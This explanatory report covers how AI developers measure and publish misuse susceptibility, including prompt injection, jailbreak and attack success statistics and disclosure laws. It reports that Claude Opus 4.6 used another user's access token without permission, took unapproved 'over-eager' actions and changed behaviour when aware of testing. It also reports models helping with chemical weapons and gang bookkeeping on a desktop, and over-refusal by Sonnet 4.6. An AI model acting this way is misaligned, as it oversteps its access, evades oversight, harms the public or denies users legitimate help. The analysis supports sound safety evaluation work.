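# Misuse susceptibility in frontier AI safety reports: how developers measure and disclose it

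## What misuse tests measure and why developers publish them

A company that releases a new AI model usually publishes a report, called a system card or model card, that describes what the model can do, how the company tested it and what safeguards are in place. Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, which build some of the most capable ("frontier") models, all publish these reports, but the lengths vary widely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 is over 200 pages long, while xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is seven pages, excluding references.

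Misuse susceptibility is how readily a model helps a person who is trying to do harm. Part of each report concerns this problem, and the developer wants to know how often the model complies when someone asks for help with fraud, malware or a weapon. System cards also include figures for several related problems, often in the same format and sometimes in the same table. A reader who confuses them will misidentify who poses the danger and who is at risk.

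### Four things a system card reports

The most direct way to measure misuse susceptibility is to send the model harmful requests and count how many it refuses. A variant adds a jailbreak, an input written to make a model do what it was trained to refuse. Both tests assume a user who wants to cause harm, and they measure how often the model agrees to help.

Developers separately measure how useful a model's help would be, using exams and practical tasks in virology, chemistry or hacking. They remove refusals first, because a refusal doesn't show how much the model knows. Anthropic tests "helpful-only" versions, stripped of safeguards and harmlessness training, and counts the best score that any version reached. xAI also removes safeguards for these tests. Its Grok 4 results show that ability and compliance can differ widely. The model scored 60% on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities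 Test, where human experts score 22.1%, but with its safeguards on, the share of openly criminal queries it answered rounds to zero.

In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. Somebody hides an instruction in a web page, an email or a file, and an AI agent (a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line) reads it during a routine job and obeys. Prompt injection figures are easy to confuse with misuse figures because both involve a malicious person, but in a prompt injection the model fails by being fooled. A model could be excellent at refusing malicious users and poor at spotting planted instructions. The terminology adds to the confusion, since some researchers speak of "direct" prompt injection when the attacker is the user. Anthropic used to publish results of that kind from one benchmark but stopped.

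A model can also cause harm that nobody requested, such as through deception, sabotage or unauthorized access. This is a safety problem but not misuse. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, someone at Anthropic asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model had no login, so it searched an internal system, found an access token, identified it as another user's, and used it.

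Misuse susceptibility refers only to a model's willingness to help with harm, but the reports do not always group their tests that way. xAI covers refusals and prompt injection together under the heading "abuse potential". Anthropic tests refusals in its chapters on safeguards and agents, but it also includes cooperation with misuse in its "alignment assessment", a chapter mostly about harm the model starts itself. The alignment assessment contains Anthropic's best-known misuse disclosure, the February 2026 finding that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were easier to misuse when operating a computer.

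### How a misuse test works

A test starts from a list of requests that the developer's own rules forbid. For its basic test, Anthropic uses about 6,000 handwritten prompts on 15 topics from its usage policy and runs them in seven languages. xAI assembled thousands of queries in six languages, each showing clear intent to commit a crime. Open requests like these are the easy cases, and recent models refuse nearly all of them. Such a test is saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish one model from another. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the company's standard set as saturated and announces a replacement built from longer conversations that resemble real traffic. Anthropic still runs its old set because a sudden drop in scores would reveal a regression, meaning that a model did worse than an earlier one on the same test.

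Misuse tests for agents include tasks to carry out as well as questions to answer. The tester gives the model working tools in an isolated environment and checks whether it carries out the tasks.

Next the developer decides which safeguards to test, because an AI product usually has several layers of them. Model-level safeguards are refusals trained into the model itself, so they apply wherever the model is used. System-level safeguards are added around the model and include standing instructions that precede every conversation (the system prompt), filters on inputs and outputs, and account monitoring. For example, xAI runs filters on Grok 4 that reject requests about biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. Developers can also remove a feature as a system-level safeguard. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic stopped letting outside programmers write the opening of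 the model's reply, an option that had been a significant route to misuse in earlier models.

Each layer can stop some requests that another would miss. A filter can catch a weapons question that the model would have answered, and the model's trained refusals can stop a request that no filter was built to detect. The layers also apply to different users. A business that builds on the bare model uses its own system prompt instead of the developer's. Ordinary users of the Grok website cannot supply a system prompt, so xAI had no reason to test jailbreaks in the system prompt for them and left that cell of its table blank.

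A test may cover the model alone, the model with added instructions, or the full product, and this choice can affect the results more than the choice of model. Anthropic ran 49 malicious prompts through Claude Code, its coding agent. The older model Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 63% of the time on its own. The refusal rate rose to 95% when Anthropic added the product's system prompt, with extra instructions, and a reminder to consider whether each opened file was malicious. The 63% rate reflects the model's training, while the 95% rate is closer to what Claude Code users encounter, since Anthropic applies both additions in the product. Neither rate accounts for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behavior.

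Tests can produce thousands of replies, so the grader is usually another AI model. OpenAI uses grading models to check each reply against its policies and reports a score called "not_unsafe", the share of replies that break no rule. xAI instead uses a model to judge whether each reply properly refuses. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give "safe completions", which means helping as far as policy allows where older models would have refused outright. A general, harmless answer to a dangerous question passes OpenAI's test, but a grader looking strictly for refusals might fail it.

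Graders also make mistakes. Anthropic and the security company Gray Swan found grading errors in a prompt-injection benchmark whose results Anthropic had been publishing, and the corrected figures may differ from those in Anthropic's earlier system cards. When the harm leaves a trace, such as an email that should not have been sent, a simple program can check for it, so the result is less open to dispute.

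Developers then combine the verdicts into one percentage, which hides a lot of detail. In a test with 15 topics of equal size, if a model went from refusing every request on one topic to helping with a tenth of them, the overall figure would drop by two thirds of a percentage point. The percentage also hides severity, because a yes-or-no verdict gives a minor lapse the same weight as a serious one.

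A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests, so developers also test harmless requests on similar subjects and count how many the model wrongly refuses, which is called over-refusal. The Claude Code test has 61 of these harmless prompts, some plainly innocent and some dual-use, like analyzing the results of an authorized penetration test. Without the added instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused more of the malicious prompts than Sonnet 4.5 (69% against 63%), but it also completed fewer of the legitimate ones (85% against 97%). Some of Haiku's apparent caution may just be a tendency to refuse anything that resembles hacking.

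### Refusal rates, attack success rates and repeated attempts

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests in a test that the model declines. The attack success rate is the share of attacks in which the model does what the attacker wanted. Some figures count each attempt as a separate attack, while others group attempts by goal and count a success if any one of many attempts at that goal worked.

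Counting by goals matters because an attacker who fails can try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The formula often doesn't hold for refusals. If it did, a 99% refusal rate would give little protection against someone who kept trying, because at *p* = 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. A pair of figures for Claude Opus 4.6 shows why it often fails. They come from a prompt-injection test, so they aren't evidence about misuse, but they are useful here because Anthropic published both the one-attempt and the many-attempt result.

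The attacker was Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that refines its attacks as it goes. The model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking (reasoning at length before acting) and no added safeguards. Single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 attempts at each goal, Shade achieved 78.6% of them.

For 0.178 and 200, the formula gives 100% to more than a dozen decimal places. If attempts were independent, the attacker would already have reached 79% after eight. The formula overestimates success because 17.8% is an average over goals of very unequal difficulty. If the attacker succeeds on 35.6% of attempts at one goal and never succeeds at another, the average is 17.8%, but no number of attempts achieves more than one of the two. Whenever goals differ in difficulty, the success rate over many attempts is lower than the formula gives for the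 average. Shade's ability to learn should have raised the success rate, which makes the shortfall stronger evidence of unequal difficulty.

The test probably used only 14 goals. Anthropic does not give the number with the results, but all twelve of its 200-attempt results for this attacker, across three models, are whole multiples of one fourteenth. With 28 goals, at least one of the twelve would likely have been an odd number of twenty-eighths. If there were 14 goals, a result of 78.6% means the attacker achieved 11 and failed at three. Each goal is then worth about seven percentage points, and the whole difference between Opus 4.6 with extended thinking (78.6%) and without it (85.7%) is one goal.

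The three goals that withstood every attempt must have been very hard to achieve. For a goal to have an even chance of withstanding 200 independent attempts, each attempt must have only about a 0.35% chance of success, roughly one-fiftieth of the average here. Anthropic adds that the set-up favored the attacker, since the model always encountered the planted text and the scenario was simple, and it expects lower rates in real use.

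Fourteen goals are weak evidence for a general point, but the same gap appears in another Anthropic test, which covered agents using a web browser in 389 scenarios, with ten attack attempts in each.

| Test and model (extended thinking, no added safeguards) | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | about 100% | 78.6% |
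| Browser, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.45% | 10 | 90% | 54.24% |
| Browser, Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.40% | 10 | 48% | 18.77% |
| Browser, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.29% | 10 | 2.9% | 2.06% |

(The browser predictions are approximate, because Anthropic counts only the injections that the model actually saw.)

Ordinary refusal rates are ambiguous in the same way. Anthropic runs each of the 49 malicious Claude Code prompts ten times and averages the results. A refusal rate of 80% could mean that every prompt gets through on two runs in ten, or that about ten prompts get through every time and the rest never do. In the first case, a user who asks ten times has an 89% chance of getting help with any given prompt on the list, whereas in the second, asking again makes no difference.

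### What the law requires developers to publish

Developers use these tests internally, mainly to catch regressions while they can still fix them with more training. Publishing the results was voluntary at first, at least in the United States. OpenAI and xAI published the GPT-5 and Grok 4 reports in August 2025, before any state disclosure law was in force. xAI said it published its report to help developers coordinate on safety, help governments write sensible laws and keep the public informed.

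California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They must publish a transparency report with each new model of that size. Most of the required contents are basic: a website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their published safety framework. A system card containing all this satisfies the law.

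SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in one of a few categories. The category closest to misuse is expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Cyberattacks count only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so on a plain reading the definition excludes a hack that a criminal directs the model through step by step. It also excludes ordinary fraud, stalking and harassment, so SB 53 doesn't require any refusal figures a system card gives for them.

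New York's RAISE Act copies most of California's requirements. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines catastrophic risk and lists the contents of the transparency report in nearly the same terms as California's law. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, so more detailed requirements may follow.

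The Illinois General Assembly went a little further with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It requires the same transparency report, except that large developers must provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format so that others can check claims about models more easily. They must also hire an independent auditor every year, who sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer complied with the act, rather than rerunning the tests. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the framework and audit requirements start a year later.

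None of the three state laws explicitly requires a developer to publish a refusal rate or an attack success rate. A large developer could meet the duty to give "results" with a paragraph of prose, as long as it was not materially false or misleading.

The European Union asks for more. Its AI Act requires makers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, and a Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Following the code is optional, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but the act's rules for these models have applied since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026. Regulators presume that a company following the code complies with the act, which means less paperwork and more legal certainty for signatories, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

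The code's safety and security chapter (European Commission, 2025) requires signatories to send a Model Report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, explain how the developer ran and scored each test, and compare the scores across model versions. For each relevant evaluation, it must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs. The developer must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model at full capability, and explain how its safeguards are robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaking.

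A developer that ran a refusal test on weapons questions would find it hard to justify leaving the result out of such a report. But the code's requirements for the Model Report do not specify a refusal rate, an attack success rate or a standard set of requests, so two companies could both comply with figures that cannot be compared. Sending the report to the AI Office also does not make it public. The European Commission allows delivery through a public link or a secure channel, and the AI Office's copy must be unredacted unless national security law requires redactions.

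## Claude Opus 4.6: one model, refusal rates from 83% to 99.6%

Figures can be hard to compare even within a single system card. In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic published results from five tests of how the model handles openly harmful or thinly disguised harmful requests. The model's scores range from 83.20% to 99.64%, but the requests, tools and instructions varied between tests.

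| Test | Harmful requests | Opus 4.6 refused | Opus 4.5 refused | Harmless requests Opus 4.6 failed to help with | Same, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions, seven languages | 15 topics | 99.64% | 99.69% | 0.68% | 0.83% |
| Less explicit questions, English | 70,000 | 99.18% | 99.28% | 0.04% | 0.83% |
| Malicious coding | 150 | 99.3% | 100% | not reported | not reported |
| Claude Code, no added instructions | 49, ten runs each | 83.20% | 77.80% | 8.25% | 6.93% |
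| Claude Code, with added instructions | 49, ten runs each | 99.59% | 97.35% | 4.41% | 3.48% |
| Computer use | 112, two runs each | 88.34% | 88.39% | not reported | not reported |

For the two question tests, "refused" means the reply was harmless, so a safe partial answer also counts. Anthropic had corrected several other scores in the report by March 6, 2026, but listed no change to these.

### Direct and disguised questions

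The basic test sends the model one message and grades the reply. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic added Hindi as a seventh language and high-yield explosives as a new topic. In May 2025, Anthropic reviewed its Claude 4 models' failures on an earlier version of the test and found that most involved requests with a subtle harmful purpose that the model had missed.

Opus 4.6 gave harmless replies 99.11% of the time in English, its lowest rate, and at least 99.61% of the time in every other language. It was also less likely to refuse harmless questions in English (0.37%) than in Arabic (1.09%) or Hindi (1.06%), so it seems a little more cautious overall in those two languages.

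The same model can also score differently on this test from one report to the next. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 99.29% in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, 98.87% in Anthropic's November 2025 report on Opus 4.5, and 97.95% in the February 2026 report. Its failure rate nearly tripled because Anthropic kept adding languages and prompts. New languages can't fully explain the increase, since its English score also fell from 99.31% to 98.60% between November and February. If the only new questions were about explosives and every topic had the same number of questions, Sonnet 4.5 must have failed about 11% of the explosives questions.

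This makes it risky to compare headline figures from different system cards. The 99.78% that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.5 in November is 0.14 percentage points above the 99.64% for Opus 4.6, nearly three times the gap between the two models on the same prompts.

Recent models do so well on direct questions that Anthropic built a harder set of prompts. It generated 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts for each of 14 policy areas, leaving out explosives, and then rewrote them in various styles. The rewriting made the harmful prompts less explicit about their purpose and added long justifications and academic settings to the harmless ones.

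The harmful half was barely harder than the basic test. Anthropic ran it only in English, so the fairest comparison is with the English scores on the basic test. Opus 4.6 scored 99.11% on the basic test and 99.18% on the harmful half, while Opus 4.5 scored 99.48% and 99.28%. The missing explosives topic makes this comparison rough, but hiding the purpose of a request clearly didn't lower either model's score much.

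The models differed far more on the harmless questions. Sonnet 4.5 wrongly refused only 0.09% of the basic ones, the lowest rate of the four models tested, but 8.50% of the rewritten ones, the highest rate, compared with 0.04% for Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic, Sonnet 4.5 tends to treat a long justification as a possible cover story, while Opus 4.6 looks at what the user is asking for. In one example, Opus 4.6 answered a medical student who gave several paragraphs of background before asking about common symptoms of chemical exposure, while Sonnet 4.5 declined.

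*Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argued that over-refusal was "the real test now". The newer results support that for single questions, because the four models differ by less than one point on the harder harmful prompts but by more than eight points on the harmless ones. Over-refusal in live use may differ from these figures, because Anthropic runs the basic harmless test without the safety filters that some users encounter.

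### Requests with unclear intent

Some requests could come from either a professional or a criminal, and a pass-or-fail grade doesn't suit them. Anthropic collected about 700 replies to such requests, used an internal tool to summarize them and had people review the findings. It then described how the models behave, without giving a score.

Opus 4.6 was more careful than Opus 4.5 in some cases. For example, it refused a question about nerve agents that Opus 4.5 had treated as emergency medicine and answered. But it took factual, technical questions at face value more often. When asked about machining a part related to firearms, it began with general advice on milling aluminum, whereas Opus 4.5 raised the firearms connection immediately. In a test case about human trafficking, Opus 4.6 treated a question about contracts as a request for ordinary business advice, while Opus 4.5 asked about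 the situation. Anthropic judged that none of this information was seriously harmful.

This looks like the same tendency that produced the excellent over-refusal score. A model that focuses more on the information requested than on the story around it will help the medical student but also miss some warning signs. The 99.18% score on less explicit requests doesn't reflect this weakness, probably because those prompts still had a recognizable harmful purpose.

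To remedy this, Anthropic changed the system prompt on Claude.ai, its consumer website. Businesses that build directly on the model wouldn't get this fix automatically.

Opus 4.6 showed a related weakness in longer conversations. Anthropic had another Claude model play the user in 98 test cases, running each one ten times. It found no statistically significant difference between Opus 4.6 and 4.5 in any of ten risk areas, but in some biology cases Opus 4.6 gave high-level help in the early turns before it recognized signs of bad intent. On child safety, Opus 4.6 gave harmless replies to 99.95% of single requests but responded appropriately throughout only 96% of conversations (±3 points). Opus 4.5 scored 99.91% and 99%.

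### Agents that write code and operate computers

The remaining tests give the model tools. The oldest, which Anthropic introduced with Claude 4, consists of 150 malicious coding requests that Anthropic described as clearly prohibited. Opus 4.6 refused 149 of them when it had the same coding tools as in Anthropic's capability tests and no extra safeguards.

The Claude Code test covers similar kinds of misuse, including malware, denial-of-service attacks and software for monitoring people without their consent. Without added instructions, Opus 4.6 failed to refuse in about 82 of 490 runs. With the product's system prompt and the reminder about malicious files, it failed to refuse in two.

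The added instructions also made Opus 4.6 more useful, raising its success rate on dual-use and harmless tasks from 91.75% to 95.59%. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* reports that an earlier version of the instructions cut Haiku 4.5's success rate on such tasks from 88.85% to 81.48%. After Anthropic revised the system prompt, the rate recovered to 87.71%, while refusals of malicious prompts rose from 96.33% to 99.17%. Because Anthropic judged the revision by its results on this test, the instructions may work somewhat less well on unfamiliar requests.

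In the computer-use test, the model works through a graphical interface and a command line. The 112 tasks cover surveillance and unauthorized data collection, harmful content, and abuse at scale. Anthropic's published examples range from drafting an extortion email to inflating a website's visitor count, so a failure can mean helping with a serious crime or breaching a platform's terms of service. This test is separate from the pilot audit behind Anthropic's better-known disclosure about computer use.

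Tools alone can't explain the lower scores. The model had coding tools in both coding tests, yet without added instructions it refused 99.3% of the 150 older requests and 83.20% of the 49 Claude Code prompts. The Claude Code prompts may be less blatant, or the Claude Code tools may make harmful jobs look more like routine work. Anthropic hasn't published the full sets, so an outsider can't tell which matters more. The cause of the computer use score is also unclear, because both the tasks and the tools differ from those in the question tests.

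The effect of instructions is much clearer, because Anthropic ran the same model on the same 49 prompts with and without them. The instructions raised the refusal rate by 16 points, three times the difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5. In its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic again found that the safety instructions on Claude.ai improved the handling of harmful requests, in both single messages and conversations.

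### Which differences are larger than chance

A test score is an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide written at Anthropic, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. A different sample would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error measures how much such scores typically vary. For a score *p* on *n* independent pass-or-fail questions, it is

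SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. When two models are tested on separate questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

On the less explicit questions, each model received 70,000 harmful prompts with extended thinking and 70,000 without, giving 140,000 replies per model. If all the replies were independent, the gap of 0.10 percentage points between Opus 4.5 and 4.6 would have a 95% interval of about 0.04 to 0.16, which excludes zero. Anthropic calls the gap statistically significant, which means only that a gap this large would be unlikely if the models were equally safe. But the gap is about one harmful reply per thousand (8.2 against 7.2), and Anthropic found no meaningful difference in safety when it read the replies.

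Even the statistical significance is somewhat uncertain, because Anthropic made several versions of each prompt. Near-copies tend to pass or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated prompts. Miller found that the correct standard error was 1.88 times the one from the simple formula on a set of math problems translated into many languages, and over three times as large on a reading test with many questions about each passage. Anthropic's basic test also consists of translations. The gap there was only 0.05 points, too small to distinguish from chance even with Anthropic's published margins.

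Clustering matters most for Claude Code, where the 490 malicious runs come from only 49 prompts. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the results of two runs of the same prompt. Ten runs of each prompt are then worth about as much as

490 / (1 + 9*ρ*)

independent prompts. If the runs have nothing in common (*ρ* = 0), that is 490. If all ten always turn out the same way (*ρ* = 1), it is 49, and nine of the ten runs add nothing. The truth is somewhere in between, and it decides what one can conclude:

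| Comparison on the malicious Claude Code prompts | Gap | 95% margin if *ρ* = 0 | 95% margin if *ρ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 against Opus 4.5, no added instructions | 5.4 points | ±4.9 | ±15.7 |
| Opus 4.6 with and without added instructions | 16.4 points | ±3.4 | ±10.6 |

The benefit of the instructions holds even in the worst case. The improvement from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 is barely significant in the best case and could easily be due to chance in the worst. Comparing the models prompt by prompt, as Miller recommends, would probably narrow these margins, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. That requires the result for each prompt, which Anthropic did not publish.

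With the instructions on, Opus 4.5 had 13 failed runs and Opus 4.6 had two. All 13 could have come from two prompts.

Repeating prompts reduces the standard error, but only to a limit. In Miller's example, where the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, running each question ten times instead of once cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by 60%. Unlimited runs would cut it by two thirds, and reducing it further requires new questions. Running each prompt only once is risky because two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models, as *evalci* (2026), a paper on statistical software for such tests, warns.

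The computer-use scores of 88.34% and 88.39% are effectively tied, since they differ by about a ninth of one attempt. No whole number of refusals out of 224 gives 88.34%, but 197 out of 223 does. Most likely, one attempt by Opus 4.6 is missing from the count and both models failed to refuse 26 times. The 95% margin of error on either score is between 4 and 6 percentage points, depending on how often the two runs of a task agree.

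Older models' scores suggest how unstable this test is. Between November and February, Haiku 4.5 rose from 72.32% to 77.68% and Sonnet 4.5 from 83.03% to 86.08%, although Anthropic describes the test as the same. The November scores are consistent with a single pass through the 112 tasks, while in February each model did them once with extended thinking and once without. Haiku's five-point rise could be due to the change of settings or to chance.

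### What a saturated test can still detect

Opus 4.5 refused all 150 malicious coding requests, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If a model fails a fraction *q* of such requests, the chance that it refuses all of *n* independent ones is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *q* gives roughly 3/*n* (the rule of three), which is 2% for 150 requests.

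The single failure by Opus 4.6 is very weak evidence of its true failure rate, because a model that fails one request in 150 on average still has a 37% chance of refusing all 150. Even this calculation assumes that the requests are a fair sample of what malicious programmers ask for. A list of blatant requests could completely miss a weakness on subtler ones.

The test can detect a large regression. If training accidentally raised the failure rate to 5%, the model would fail seven or eight requests on average, and the chance of at most one failure would be about 0.4%. A rise from 0.5% to 1% would probably go unnoticed.

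The basic question tests serve the same purpose with many more prompts. Early in the training of Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that the model was refusing too many harmless requests. It traced the problem to prompts containing images and reduced it with further training. The published over-refusal rate of 0.68% is for the model after that further training.

Developers have to write harder requests to separate good models again. A web page titled *Claude Code* reproduces results from a later version of the Claude Code test, which Anthropic ran for its Claude Mythos Preview model with new tasks about creating ransomware. Without the reminder about malicious files, Mythos Preview refused 96.72% of the malicious requests and Opus 4.6 refused 83.31%. Opus 4.6's earlier 99.59% included that reminder, so the drop doesn't show how much harder the new tasks are. Anthropic seems to have stopped using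 the 150 coding requests, which no longer appear among the agent tests in the contents list of its Claude Opus 4.8 report. The agent tests listed there cover Claude Code, computer use and malicious influence campaigns.

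## Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6: weaker refusals when operating a computer

In its system card of February 5, 2026, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both showed "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse" when they operated a computer through its graphical interface. It added that the models had knowingly given small amounts of help with chemical weapons and "other heinous crimes". The evidence came from a pilot study, which Anthropic describes in two paragraphs, rather than from its refusal tests.

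### The pilot study

The pilot was an offshoot of Anthropic's automated behavioral audit. In the audit, one AI model (the auditor) plays the user and tries to elicit bad behavior from the model under test (the target), and a model then scores the transcripts. For Opus 4.6, the auditor was a helpful-only version of Opus 4.5, and it investigated each target about 2,400 times. The main audit takes place in text, so the auditor makes up the results of any tools the target uses.

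For the pilot, Anthropic let the auditor give the target a working desktop on an isolated computer, with common office programs such as a word processor and a spreadsheet. The auditor could also change the computer from a command line, for example by planting files so that the target could come across incriminating records while doing a job.

Anthropic describes two of the results. In one, Opus 4.6 put detailed instructions for producing a chemical weapon into a spreadsheet. In the other, it did bookkeeping for what the scenario strongly implied was a gang involved in serious crimes. Anthropic's list of key findings uses the phrase "in small ways", which fits the bookkeeping better than the weapon instructions. Anthropic doesn't explain why it considers the instructions a small contribution. One possible reason is that the weapon dates from the First World War, so the instructions may add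 little to published knowledge.

"Elevated" here means relative to text, not to an earlier model. Some kinds of misuse that Anthropic saw on the desktop were "absent or much rarer in text-only interactions". Opus 4.5 did about as badly in the pilot, and Anthropic concluded that the problem was not new. The finding is probably missing from the system card's abstract because the abstract mentions behaviors that had increased, such as taking unapproved actions on a computer, and there was no sign that this one had.

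Opus 4.6 also had some serious failures in text. Anthropic found rare transcripts from the main audit in which the model gave substantial help with explosives or illegal drugs, which is arguably worse than keeping a gang's financial records.

Anthropic published no failure rate, number of investigations or confidence interval for the pilot. It reports in the same system card that Opus 4.6 cooperates with harmful users about as rarely as the best-aligned recent models, but the audit scores behind that statement exclude the desktop pilot.

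Two cases can still be good evidence of a gap, because the comparison group is large. Suppose the pilot had 100 investigations and none of the 2,400 text investigations produced anything similar. If the desktop made no difference, the chance that both cases would turn up in the pilot is

(100 / 2,500) × (99 / 2,499) ≈ 0.16%

However, many of the audit's scenarios have nothing to do with weapons or organized crime. If the pilot had 100 investigations and only 240 of the text investigations gave the model a comparable opportunity to fail, the chance that both failures would occur in the pilot by luck rises to about 9%, which is much weaker evidence of a real gap. Both numbers are hypothetical, and the strength of the evidence depends on the real ones. The size of the gap is even less certain, since two failures would be a rate of 10% in a pilot of 20 investigations but 1% in a pilot of 200.

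### Why the 112-task test showed no gap

Opus 4.6 and 4.5 tied on Anthropic's standard test of malicious computer use, which is consistent with the pilot. The test compares models with one another, so two models with the same weakness should get similar scores. Detecting a gap between desktop and text settings would require giving a model the same tasks in both, and Anthropic published no text version of this test.

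Both models refused less often on this test than on text questions. This could be because they refuse less readily when operating a computer, or just because the requests were different.

The standard test also covers different kinds of misuse from the pilot. Anthropic mentions that Opus 4.6 refused to post fake customer testimonials and to automatically like videos. A model could refuse all such tasks and still help someone poison people or manage a gang's finances.

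The auditor's persistence may also matter. In the audit, a single investigation can include dozens of separate conversations, and the auditor can change its approach when the target refuses. The standard test makes two fixed attempts at each task, so if the pilot worked the same way as the audit, its auditor had many more chances to get help.

A test of the gap itself could be small. Anthropic could run each of the 112 tasks once on the desktop and once in text, then look only at those the model refused in one setting and carried out in the other. If the setting made no difference, the refusal would be equally likely to occur in either one. Suppose the model refused six tasks in text but carried them out on the desktop, and never the reverse. The probability of all six going the same way, in either direction, would be 2 × (1/2)^6, or about 3%, which is below the usual 5% threshold for statistical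 significance.

### Does safety training carry over to the desktop?

Anthropic's explanation is that its standard alignment training is probably "less effective in GUI settings" (graphical user interfaces). Training can cover only some of the situations a model will encounter, so the model has to generalize to the rest. A model that learned to refuse mostly from conversations might react differently when the evidence of a crime is in a spreadsheet on its screen.

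The best support for this explanation comes from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model that Anthropic tested in the same way that month. Anthropic found that its alignment was "noticeably more erratic" on the desktop than in text or with other tools. The model completed simple spreadsheet tasks clearly connected to hacking, organ theft and human trafficking, which Anthropic says it would have refused outside a graphical interface. It also refused some harmless requests for flimsy reasons. For example, it declined to work with a company's password-protected personnel files even though the user had supplied the password.

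The model needlessly refused some harmless requests as well as complying with harmful ones, which suggests that it judges requests less accurately on the desktop, as one would expect if its training had carried over poorly. If the desktop had simply made the model more obliging, it should have refused fewer harmless requests too. Sonnet 4.6 also had Anthropic's best results so far for cooperation with misuse in the main audit, so the progress in text had not solved the problem on the desktop.

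Opus 4.6 was also sometimes "over-eager", meaning that it took steps the user had not approved in order to finish a job. This isn't misuse, but like the weaker refusals, it depended on the setting. Adding instructions reduced the behavior in some coding work but not on graphical tasks. Sonnet 4.6 was even more over-eager on graphical tasks by default, but instructions did help. Developers can therefore influence at least this part of a model's behavior on a desktop.

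The first of two other plausible explanations for the misuse finding is that models are less likely to detect harm when doing a job than when answering a question. In a bookkeeping task, for example, the crime is in the background of routine work. Anthropic also saw Sonnet 4.6 help with harm during programming tasks that didn't involve a desktop. On this view, the graphical interface matters less than whether the model is doing a job.

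The second explanation is that a working desktop looks less like a test. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested moderately affected its behavior, mainly its willingness to cooperate with misuse or harmful instructions. In the main audit, another model invents the tool results, and the target may notice that they look fake. If the desktop was more convincing, the pilot may better reflect how the model responds to real criminals, and the text audit's scores may make the model look safer than it is. This explanation doesn't account for Sonnet 4.6's needless refusals, though.

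Anthropic could separate these explanations by giving the model the same job and planted files on the same isolated computer, but with a command line instead of the graphical interface. If the model then refused, the graphical interface would be the likely cause. If it still complied, the cause would more likely be the work or the realism. Anthropic says Sonnet 4.6 would refuse the spreadsheet tasks outside a graphical interface, which favors its own explanation, but it gives no figures for this comparison and doesn't say whether the tools in the other settings were real or simulated.

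These results cover only model-level safeguards. Anthropic has extra protections outside the model for the most dangerous kinds of misuse, especially biological weapons that could cause a pandemic, but the audit doesn't test them. A filter of that kind might have caught the weapon instructions if it covered chemical weapons and could read what the model typed into the spreadsheet. It would be much less likely to flag a gang's accounts.

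### From the system card to the headlines

The finding became widely known through the *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, which Anthropic published on February 10, five days after the system card. The report covers the risk that the model might act on its own in ways that later contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by tampering with safety research. It explicitly excludes threats in which people who intend harm play a central role, so the desktop misuse was outside its scope. The sentence about "heinous crimes" appears there only because Anthropic reprinted the system card's full list of 16 key findings on alignment.

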